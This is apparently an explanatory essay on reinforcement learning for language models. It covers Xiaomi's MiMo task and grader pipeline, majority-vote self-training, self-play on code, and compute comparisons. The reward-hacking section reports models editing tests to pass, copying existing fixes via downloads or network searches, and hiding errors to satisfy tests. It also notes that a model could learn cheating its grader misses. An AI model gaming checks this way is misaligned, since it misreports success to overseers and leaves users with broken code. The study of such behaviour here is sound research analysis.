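| Input | From people | From models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tasks | Pull requests, bug reports, existing programs, requests from Xiaomi employees | Missing task descriptions, new tasks built from existing code |
| Office environments | Real files, a survey of common professional tasks | Imitation software, further files and databases |
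| Verifiers | Reference solutions, confirmed security bugs | Tests for employee requests, audits of the tests |
| Graders | Criteria for good work | Grades, rubrics for individual tasks |
| Training code and choice of data | Algorithm, mix of fields, filters | Success rates that decide which groups to discard |

If a pull request comes with a bug report that describes the change well, the report becomes the task. Otherwise a language model, instructed not to reveal how the human solution works, writes a description from it. Xiaomi's employees contributed everyday programming requests, and agents wrote tests for them. Other agents look for useful functions in existing programs and turn them into tasks, or expand a task until it involves several connected parts of a program.

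Office software is harder to use in training because real services have delays and usage limits and don't return to their starting state after each attempt. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents that build local imitations of these services, including their error messages. Other agents fill each environment with files and databases, and a reviewing agent checks that names, dates and figures agree.

Tests can be wrong, so Xiaomi also checks them. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then reads the attempts, decides for itself which are correct, and compares its verdicts with the test results. The tests may be too lax if an attempt passes but looks wrong, or too strict if it fails but looks right. Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to remove those that give different results for the same program.

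In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent has to find an input that triggers a known bug. Large programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the agent triggered the right bug. The verifier accepts an input only if the type of error and the function where it occurs match the original bug report. A simple text comparison can check this.

Models therefore did much of the work, but much of the information in the tests comes from the programmers who fixed the original bugs and the people who confirmed the security flaws.

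### Sharing credit among passing attempts

The grader that shifts credit from worse passing solutions to better ones can read the code and run further tests. It ranks the passing solutions by five criteria, including whether the approach suits the problem, whether the solution changes more than necessary, and whether the code follows the project's conventions. The software turns the ranking into a quality factor f, between 0 and 1, for each passing solution.

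In the earlier group of 16 attempts with 4 successes, each success had an advantage of +0.75, for a total of 3. Suppose two of the successful programs are good and two are clumsy, with quality factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by these factors shrinks the total to 2.25. The software restores it by multiplying all four advantages by

λ = 3 / 2.25 = 1.33.

The good programs end up with +1 each, the clumsy ones end up with +0.5, and the failures stay at −0.25. Without λ, the penalties would outweigh the rewards, which can make the model's choices too random. In practice, Xiaomi caps λ so that no single attempt gets too much weight.

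For some tasks that the model usually solves, an agent studies earlier attempts and writes a rubric. A grader then scores each new attempt on the quality of the solution and the way the model worked. The reward is the test result (1 or 0) multiplied by both scores. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and one with 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. A group in which every attempt passes can therefore still provide a training signal.

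With either method, the grader may rank two working programs in the wrong order, but it can't make a broken one count as a success.

Xiaomi compared Flash with and without this grader. Without it, the model wrote longer attempts and took more and more turns per task. More attempts hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With the grader, the number of turns stayed roughly level, and the pass rate was still rising at step 52, the last step reported.

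The code differed too. Without the grader, the model increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and added code for situations that might come up in the tests, changes that can help a program pass but make it harder to maintain. With the grader, the model's edits were smaller and closer to the request. This is only one pair of runs, and the grader also used extra compute, but the result suggests that tests alone leave out part of what people want from a program.

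### Reward hacking and the 2% figure

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the tests to make them all pass.

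MiMo tended to look up the answer. It installed newer versions of a program to copy the fix, downloaded repaired files, or searched for the original discussion of the bug.

Xiaomi removed leftover files and later versions of the code from the environments, restricted network access, and instructed the model not to retrieve existing solutions. It then had a "hack agent" search for remaining loopholes, and the agent found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat in any environment.

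During RL, the grader looks for cheating that the earlier search missed, and a confirmed case gets a reward of 0. If one of the four successes in the example turns out to be a copied answer, its advantage falls from +0.75 to about −0.19. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout both runs.

That is a low rate, but 2% of the rollouts in a step would still be about 500. If only half of all rollouts succeed, 2% of rollouts amounts to 4% of the successful ones, which are the ones that training reinforces. The figure also covers only cases where the grader found evidence that the model had relied on a leaked or outside answer. Code that hides errors to pass the tests may rank lower, but it doesn't count as cheating.

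Using the same grader for training and for measuring cheating creates a further problem. Training penalizes the cheating that the grader catches and rewards any that it misses, so the model could learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A steady detected rate below 2% could therefore mean either that the defenses prevent cheating or that the grader is missing more of it. Planting known cheats among the attempts and counting how many the grader finds would help distinguish these explanations.

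### AlphaZero and exact rules

Board games avoid most of these problems because their rules define success exactly. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points to AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind gave it the rules and had it play against itself, a method called *self-play*.

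AlphaZero's tasks and grades came from the rules of each game, which determined the legal moves and the winner, so it needed no human games and no separate grader. It played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same pace and the games never became too easy. People still wrote the learning algorithm and chose the games.

Language models rarely have both of these advantages. Most questions have no exact rule for recognizing a good answer, and a fixed set of questions doesn't get harder as the model improves. Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace the missing inputs one at a time.

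### A majority vote instead of an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions themselves without using the answer key. The model attempts each question 64 times, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that give that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

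Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell slightly on a set of graduate-level science questions. The votes may not account for all of this gain, because Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised this model's scores on both mathematics benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B is a safer guide to the effect of the votes, and it gained 8.2 points on average over the four benchmarks, compared with 23.8 for the Qwen model.

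The gains were smallest on the tasks the model did worst on before training. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a sharper contrast, in which TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.8% to 62.1% on one set of tasks but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on another.

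A model can learn from votes that are often wrong because a wrong vote can still give most attempts the correct reward. On AIME 2024, the initial vote picked the right answer 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7 and ten attempts give 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The vote picks 3, the most common answer, so two attempts get an undeserved reward, but the other eight correctly get 0.

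This makes the votes look more useful than they are. With a real answer key, all ten attempts would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the vote, it learns only to answer 3 more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training on a single question pushes the model towards whichever answer it already favored, right or wrong.

In practice, each training step uses a batch of questions, and all of them change the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculate that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch. A hundred correct rewards that push the weights in the same direction have a hundred times the effect of one, but a hundred errors that push in unrelated directions have only about ten times the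 effect of one because they partly cancel out.

Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards on purpose to see how the errors changed the resulting update. They compared its direction with that of the update from the correct rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. Reversing the same share according to the length of the answer lowered it to 0.29, because all the errors pushed the update in a similar direction. Errors in majority votes behaved like random ones.

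Training by majority vote can transfer knowledge from questions the model gets right to similar ones it gets wrong. After 20 training steps, the model's most common answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. None of these problems were deliberately used in training.

Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2%. The difference was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose by 26.2 points with correct answers and 23.7 points with majority votes. Training without an answer key therefore produced most of the gain in reliability on single attempts, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote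 accuracy.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for much longer than twenty steps and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers. At its best, the self-trained model scored about twice as high as before training, and on two of three training sets it matched the copy's best results.

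On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The self-assigned reward jumped just as the test scores fell, because the model had started writing almost random text that ended in the same answer to nearly every question. When all attempts at a question agree, they all get the full reward, whatever the question is.

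*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this. After 846 training steps, a small Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts also gave 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three other Qwen models. Its alternative method, which also uses rephrased versions of the questions, remained stable.

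Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They checked the model on 1% of the problems, whose answers they knew, and stopped when the score peaked.
- **Fixing the votes.** The base model voted once, before training, and its answers stayed in use throughout. This prevented the collapse and worked about as well as updating the votes.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and reached about the same level as training on correct answers to all of them.

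Stopping early again requires an answer key, though only for about 174 problems. Fixed votes need no outside answers, but they can't become more accurate as the model improves. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes push the weights much less in the right direction than fresh votes do, so there may be a trade-off between stability and progress. Easy problems are safe because the model already gets most of them right, which also limits how much it can learn from them.

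### Models that write their own problems

TTRL still needs people to supply questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the questions and the Python interpreter works out the answers. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then practices three kinds of task: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits a set of example inputs and outputs.

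The model also gets a reward for proposing suitable tasks. If it solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, or 0 if it never succeeds. A task it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This encourages the model to propose tasks that are hard but possible, and their difficulty can rise as the model improves.

Training started from a single program that returns its own input. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model gained 10.2 points on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks, and scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, so the method may depend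 on skills or habits that Qwen models already have.

The "zero" in the name means that people supplied no training problems, but they still wrote the Python interpreter, chose the three kinds of task and designed the rewards. The interpreter checks answers by running code, so a wrong answer can't pass by being persuasive, which makes the method much safer than a majority vote. But it provides information only about Python. Wei and colleagues compare the model to a person whose only experience is with a Python interpreter. That person could learn every detail of the language, but not what real software projects contain.

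In R-Zero, also from 2025, a challenger model writes questions and a solver model learns to answer them. Wilson and colleagues list it among the methods that get their rewards from majority votes. Since models supply both the questions and the rewards, R-Zero is more self-sufficient than Absolute Zero, but it has no interpreter to catch a wrong answer when the solver's attempts agree on it.

### Self-play on real software

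Wei and colleagues wanted self-play that could also teach a model about real software. Their model receives a complete, runnable software project and plays two roles. As the bug writer, it finds out how to run the project's tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens some tests to hide the damage. As the repairer, it gets the removed tests and has to make them pass. Before a bug goes to the repairer, software checks that it causes tests to fail.

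The bug writer gets a higher reward for harder bugs, as long as the repairer sometimes succeeds. After 150 steps, a 32-billion-parameter model had gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a comparison model trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. Continuing to write new bugs also worked better than training on bugs from earlier self-play.

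People contributed more than the small list of inputs suggests. When they only asked the model to introduce bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. It did best when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes. They also told it to look for existing test files, so the rewards still depended on tests that the projects' developers had written. Every bug was certain to have a solution because people had already made the original code work.

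Wei and colleagues also explain why such self-play could stall, unlike AlphaZero's. Winning at Go is the whole goal, so a stronger opponent always provides useful practice. But a bug writer is rewarded for making the repairer fail at a certain rate, whether or not the repairer learns anything. It could hide a program that fails at random, which the repairer can never learn to fix. Or it could keep using one kind of task, such as multiplying two numbers, and only make the numbers longer. The repairer would keep failing at the desired rate while learning almost nothing new. Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on a wide range of real code and not letting the bug writer perfect its strategy.

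Liang, Huang and colleagues (November 2026) found much smaller gains from self-play in *SWE-growth*. They ran their own version of the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially scored 27.7% on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 28.2% after a warm-up on another model's work, 28.6% after one round of self-play and 29.1% after a second. Scores varied by about 1.3 points between evaluations, so the improvement may be partly or entirely noise.

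Liang and colleagues also examined 63 groups of four attempts at the model's own tasks. In 47 groups every attempt failed, and in 3 every attempt succeeded, so 79% of the groups provided no training signal. A stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. They used the teacher's repairs for SFT on tasks the model always failed, then applied RL to tasks it could sometimes solve. This raised the score to 31.7%. With a teacher but without their method of selecting tasks, the score was 29.9%.

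The two studies differ in model, scale and group size, so the second doesn't refute the first. But the second does show that an endless supply of new tasks isn't enough if most are too hard. The teacher helped the model overcome this problem, but using it reintroduced distillation into the training.

### Learning from the world

None of these systems removes every outside input:

| System | Who writes the tasks | What decides the reward |
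| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | The program, through self-play | The rules of the game |
| TTRL | People | The model's majority vote |
| Absolute Zero | The model | The Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | A challenger model | The solver's majority vote |
| Software self-play | The model, from human code | Tests from real projects |
| *SWE-growth* | The model, from human code | Tests, with help from a teacher model |

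One can object that improvement against a verifier isn't self-improvement, because test results can bring in information the model lacks. The model is learning from the world, or from whoever wrote the test. The experiments with majority votes support this view. When trained on correct answers, the same model kept improving past the point where the version trained on its own majority votes had collapsed.

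But people learn from outside feedback too. A programmer who runs her code, sees it fail and works out why has improved her own skills, even though she didn't write the compiler. Similarly, *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own predictions of how many steps remained in a task to reward robots and recognize success. The robots practiced with little supervision and learned new skills. It would be odd to say that this wasn't self-improvement because the physical world determined what happened when they moved.

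This reply is partly convincing, since hardly any human learning would count as self-improvement if using outside information ruled it out. But the programmer also decides what to practice, notices when a test is wrong, and looks for a new source of feedback when she can no longer learn from the old one. In Xiaomi's run, people did much of this work or built agents to do it. Absolute Zero's model chose its own practice problems, but only within three formats that people had designed.

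Who keeps the feedback useful therefore matters more than whether it comes from outside the model. A Python interpreter takes little compute to run and gives the same correct answer however capable the model becomes. Xiaomi's repeated searches for loopholes show that test suites for real software need constant repair, and a more capable model may find loopholes that a weaker one missed. A model that could maintain its own tests without corrupting them would supply much more of its own training signal than any system in the table does.

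## Comparing RL with other training at the same cost

A model that practices against good tests learns from its own attempts, but more ordinary training might have improved it just as much for the same money. A developer could check this by making several copies of one starting model, spending the same amount on training each, and testing them all on tasks that played no role in training. One copy would get RL, and the table lists three alternatives for the others.

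| Alternative to RL | What the model learns from | What it would mean if RL did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More pretraining or mid-training | Text from outside | Practice with feedback is worth more than additional text |
| SFT on a stronger model's answers | Another model's solutions | The model gains more from its own attempts than from imitating a better model |
| SFT on the model's own successes | Its own attempts, without the failures | RL adds something beyond filtering by a verifier |

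SFT on a model's own successes is essentially STaR, so like RL, it meets the weakest meaning of self-improvement. If it matched RL, the model would still have improved by learning from its own attempts, but with a simpler method. The case for self-improvement would be weaker if more pretraining matched RL, because learning from the model's own attempts would then have no advantage over ordinary training.

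Such a test should compare the methods at more than one training budget. ScaleRL's performance curves cross, so the option that performs better after a short run can do worse after a longer one.

### What counts as cost

Researchers usually measure training in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. For a model with N parameters, processing a token takes about 2N FLOPs and training on it takes about 6N. In RL, the model also generates its training text, so each token of a rollout takes 2N to generate and 6N to learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds another 2N, because its version of GRPO runs every rollout through a frozen reference model to limit how far the new model drifts. The total is 10N per token of RL, two thirds more than for a token of pretraining. In their experiments with arithmetic stories, Zhang and colleagues similarly converted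 RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens.

At 8N per token, the RL run of Xiaomi's Pro model took about as many FLOPs as 110 to 150 billion tokens of pretraining. That is roughly half a percent of the pretraining Pro had already had. (The true share is higher, since the formula ignores the extra computation that very long texts require.)

FLOPs also understate the monetary cost of RL. By the formula, generating rollouts should cost a third as much as updating the weights, but *MiMo-V2.6* reports almost equal costs for the two. Models generate text one token at a time, which uses processors less efficiently than training does. Agents also spend time waiting for their tools, and some groups of rollouts are discarded after they are generated. RL therefore costs more than pretraining at equal FLOPs.

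The total compute for RL also includes grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides an RL budget into rollouts, weight updates and reward models. When simple rules check the answers, nearly all the compute outside the updates goes to rollouts, but a reward model takes a noticeable share. The best division changed with the size of the model, the budget and the type of reward, so no single division can represent RL at every budget.

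### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

Repeating both pretraining and RL many times is affordable only with small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, from July 2026, did this with models that know nothing but chess. They have 5 million to 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens for writing down moves. Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess.
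2. In SFT, it learns to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. Another pretrained model wrote the example continuations, and a chess program picked the best one.
3. In RL, it practices on chess puzzles with GRPO. It gets a reward of 1 if it finds every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

The researchers ran RL on 36 models that differed in size and in the amount of pretraining. They then fitted a formula to the share of medium-hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt:

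R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref), where

- L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens
- C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOPs.

The first term, f(L), is the score at the reference amount of RL. With the published values, it is 14% for a model with a loss of 0.55 and 24% for one with a loss of 0.50. The second term, g, is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. Training on ten times as many games raises g by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and making the model ten times larger raises it by 0.4 to 1.4. A better-pretrained model therefore scores higher after the same amount of RL and gains more from additional RL.

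The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs were too short to reach one. Only the smallest models in the RL experiments, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough to show where they would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for the models with more thorough pretraining.

When the budget was small, it was best to put almost all of it into pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieved little. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains and the best share for RL grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of RL in the best runs rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula, which also lets the size of the model grow with the budget, gives about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. The exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend, since many other splits would have scored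 almost as well.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. When the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

### What RL changed in the chess models

In chess, one can calculate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model, raising all the old probabilities to the same power would reproduce the new ones. Doing this matched the new probabilities only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied greatly between positions.

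On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move the model already favored. These gains and losses partly cancel out, which helps explain why the chance of success in 16 attempts barely changed. RL also led the models to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

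### How far the chess result carries

The comparison favors RL in one respect, because RL used puzzles, as the test does, whereas extra pretraining used ordinary games. Some of RL's benefit may therefore come from practicing the tested task. Checking this would require spending the same compute on SFT with more puzzles and their solutions, but the experiment kept SFT the same. SFT with written-out continuations left the models worse at solving puzzles in one attempt than SFT on the moves alone, so some of the RL compute may have gone toward making up for that.

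The formula is least accurate when predicting the scores of larger models, which is where accuracy matters most. When the researchers left out all models of one size and predicted their scores from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. A test on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same two relationships, with pretraining loss predicting the score after RL and more pretraining making RL more productive, but it did not test the best split of compute between pretraining and RL.

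The chess result may not apply to Xiaomi's Pro. It would imply that Xiaomi, which used about half a percent of its FLOPs for RL, should have used dozens of times more, but Pro has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model used to derive the formula. Pro's tasks are also much harder to produce and check than chess puzzles, and more RL compute is of little use without enough good tasks.

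*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model of pretraining, SFT and RL, and finds that the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls, so the upward trend may not last. In this model, pretraining followed by SFT alone beats pretraining followed by RL alone at small budgets but does worse at large ones, because errors in the SFT examples limit the SFT-trained model's performance. The more errors the examples contain, the larger RL's share should be.

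### RL against the model's own successes

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with SFT on the model's own correct answers to see what RL adds to a verifier. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had only been pretrained. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers in several steps, then calculate a final value such as the sum.

For SFT, the model attempted each of 100 problems 192 times, and training used only the correct attempts. GRPO used the same total of 19,200 attempts but spread them over 300 steps, with the model improving between steps. Chaudhry repeated the comparison with easy problems, a mix of difficulties, and 73 problems that the model could sometimes solve. The table shows the range of scores across the three sets.

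| | All 300 test problems | 100 hard test problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| SFT on own successes | 65.9% to 69.6% | 23.3% to 29.7% |
| GRPO | 74.3% to 78.8% | 40.7% to 58.0% |

GRPO led SFT by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the set of 73 problems, where it also had more attempts than SFT. Better tuning can't explain the lead, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for SFT on each set and only one for GRPO. The amount of training text can't explain it either, because SFT trained on almost four times as many tokens as GRPO on the easy set and still scored lower. Random rewards lowered the score to 47.7%, so the information in the rewards mattered.

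One reason for the difference is that correct attempts come mostly from easy problems. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts. GRPO makes eight attempts at every problem each time it comes up, and easy problems stop affecting training once the model always solves them.

GRPO also learns from the model's new attempts as it improves. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of SFT, each on new attempts from the latest model, the score rose by 3.2 points, or about 30% of GRPO's lead. This is weak evidence that fresh attempts matter, because testing the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% reflects several differences together, including that GRPO learns from failures and updates the model that generates the attempts 300 times instead of three.

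SFT might catch up with more frequent updates. Chaudhry cites 2025 experiments by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues in which the model wrote new attempts at every iteration and filtered training came close to GRPO. The comparison as a whole supports the idea that a model gains from practicing with its own improved attempts, but not that only RL can provide this gain. It also shows no sign of new abilities, since with 64 attempts the untrained model solved 98% of a sample of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

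### RL and a stronger model's answers

SFT on a stronger model's answers can be harder for RL to beat, but software bugs have made it look weak. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in widely used training programs. The more serious one affected training that split each batch into several parts to save memory. The program calculated the correct weight change for every part but applied only the first part's change. The other bug gave the parts equal weight even if they contained different amounts of text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixing both bugs raised the average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, with no change in the method or the data.

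These bugs partly explain why several published methods that mix RL with a stronger model's answers appeared to beat plain SFT. Limozin and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct software. SFT on about 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 52.2 on six mathematics benchmarks, and 500 steps of RL then raised it to 57.0. The best reported average for a mixed method was 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, SFT alone reached 33.9 and RL raised this to 43.7, while none of the mixed methods scored above 21.5.

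With larger weight changes per step, the Qwen model scored 55.6 after 50 RL steps, which was about 70% of the gain from RL in a tenth of the steps. SFT and these 50 steps together took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for two of the mixed methods.

These figures cover only the training of the 7-billion-parameter model, not the compute DeepSeek-R1 used to write the solutions. The experiment also doesn't compare RL with SFT at equal compute, which would require a third model that skips RL and uses the same compute to train on more of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The results show that RL can still improve a model after SFT on a stronger model's answers, and that comparing a method with a faulty alternative can make it look better than it is.

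### Where MiMo's points came from

Xiaomi didn't compare RL with other training at equal cost, but its scores give a rough idea of how much each stage contributed. On DeepSWE, the previous model scored 19.0%, and Pro scored 58.4% at the start of the RL curve and 72.6% at the end, so about three quarters of the gain came before RL.

This share is uncertain for several reasons. The 19.0% comes from Xiaomi's table of finished models, while the other two scores come from its training curve, so the test settings may differ. Any difference is probably too small to matter, since the finished new model scores 71.9% in the same table. Xiaomi also doesn't state whether the first point on the curve precedes all RL. If it came after a few steps, RL's share is larger. The previous model had also been through its own post-training, so the 39.4 points before RL are the difference between two generations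 of models, not the effect of particular training stages.

RL's share of the progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Before RL, the failure rate fell from 81% to 41.6%, or by about half. RL then removed a third of the remaining failures. If one compares the stages by the proportion of remaining failures each removed, RL accounts for 39% of the progress instead of 26%.

RL added 14.2 points for $2.6 million, or about 5.5 points per million dollars. The work before RL would match that rate if it had cost $7.2 million, but Xiaomi doesn't publish its cost, so it's unclear which stage was the better investment. Knowing the cost would only allow a comparison of average returns on money already spent. A developer deciding what to do next needs to know how much another million dollars would add in each stage.

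Xiaomi also reports scores for a smaller model at three points in its training. It took Qwen3.5-9B, an existing 9-billion-parameter model, trained it by SFT on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo, and then applied RL.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After RL | RL's share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 19% |
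| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 61% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 82% |

Across all 11 benchmarks in *MiMo-V2.6*, distillation added an average of 16.2 points and RL added 7.5. RL's share of the combined gain varied widely, even between similar benchmarks. It was 19% on SWE-bench Pro and 82% on SWE-bench Verified, though both consist of real software problems.

The harness matters as well. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi ran SWE-bench Verified in seven harnesses, and the average score rose from 53.1 to 62.3 with distillation and then to 65.7 with RL. RL accounted for only 27% of the total gain. One likely reason is that distillation taught the model to work in harnesses where Qwen3.5-9B had scored poorly.

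The RL scores in the table come from separate runs for different fields, so no single model achieved all of them. Xiaomi doesn't report what either stage cost, so we can't tell which one improved scores more for the same spending.

### Why the order of stages matters

The share of the improvement credited to each stage also depends on the order of the stages. Suppose a model starts at 20%, would reach 50% with distillation alone or 45% with RL alone, and reaches 60% with both. If distillation comes first, it adds 30 points and RL adds 10. If RL comes first, it adds 25 and distillation adds 15. RL's share of the total gain is therefore a quarter in the first case and five eighths in the second. The order matters here because both stages teach the model some of the same things.

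One stage can also depend on another, as RL depended on mid-training in the earlier experiments. Qwen3.5-9B started at 5% on AutomationBench, so RL might have achieved little there without distillation first.

Xiaomi would need a fourth version of the 9-billion-parameter model, trained with RL but without distillation, to measure how much each stage adds on its own and how much of the gain depends on using both.

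### Distillation passes on earlier RL

The effects of distillation and RL are also hard to separate because the teacher may itself have been trained with RL. The 9-billion-parameter model learned from MiMo, whose score on AutomationBench had risen during RL, so some of the 25 points that distillation added on that benchmark probably come from MiMo's RL. Xiaomi could measure this by distilling one copy of the small model from the version of MiMo from before RL and another from the version after it.

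There is good evidence that such gains carry over. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train several teacher models, each in a different field. A single student model then generated its own attempts and was trained on the teachers' feedback. The student acquired nearly all of each teacher's ability and did better than a model trained with RL on all the fields at once.

A comparison at equal cost therefore has to settle whether to include the cost of training the teacher. If the teacher already exists, the student's developer pays only for its answers or judgments, and distillation looks cheap. If the developer has to train the teacher first, the cost of the teacher's RL should be included, perhaps divided among all the students that will learn from it. Whether the teacher's training is included also affects what counts as self-improvement. The 9-billion-parameter model improved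 by learning from a teacher, but the teacher had learned partly from its own attempts. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no better teacher to use, so the useful comparison is among RL, SFT on the model's own successes, and more pretraining or mid-training.

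## Does a better model make the next round of training more productive?

A developer with the strongest model available has no better model to distill from, but can use that model to help build the next one. The model can write training code, choose which experiments to run, or build tasks, as agents did for MiMo. Whether improvement compounds depends on how much this help grows with each generation and how much harder further improvements become to find.

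### Gains that shrink or grow

Suppose the first round of development improves a model by g on a scale with no maximum, and each later round brings r times the gain of the round before. For any r other than 1, the total gain after n rounds is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at g / (1 − r). With g = 4 and r = 0.5, the rounds add 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the total approaches 8. When r is exactly 1, every round adds another 4. Gains compound only when r is above 1.

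| r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 80 | none |
| 1.1 | 24 | 64 | 229 | none |

After five rounds, a change in budget could still explain the difference between the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. After 20 rounds, the totals are far apart. Totals alone therefore can't show whether r is above or below 1 after only a few generations of models.

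The number r also describes gains per round, not per month. Suppose r is 0.8, but the model's help shortens each round, from 10 months to 7 and then to 4.9. Gains of 4, 3.2 and 2.56 per round are then 0.40, 0.46 and 0.52 per month, yet the total can never exceed 20. Progress can therefore speed up for a year or two even if the gains eventually run out.

### Estimating r for a real developer

To estimate r, a developer would need the gains from at least two rounds that used the same staff, compute and data budget, but real developers increase all three. Suppose the gain rises from 10 to 12 while spending doubles, and that gains grow with the square root of spending. Doubling spending would then multiply the gain by 1.41 even without a better model. At constant spending, the second gain would have been about 8.5, so r is about 0.85 rather than 1.2.

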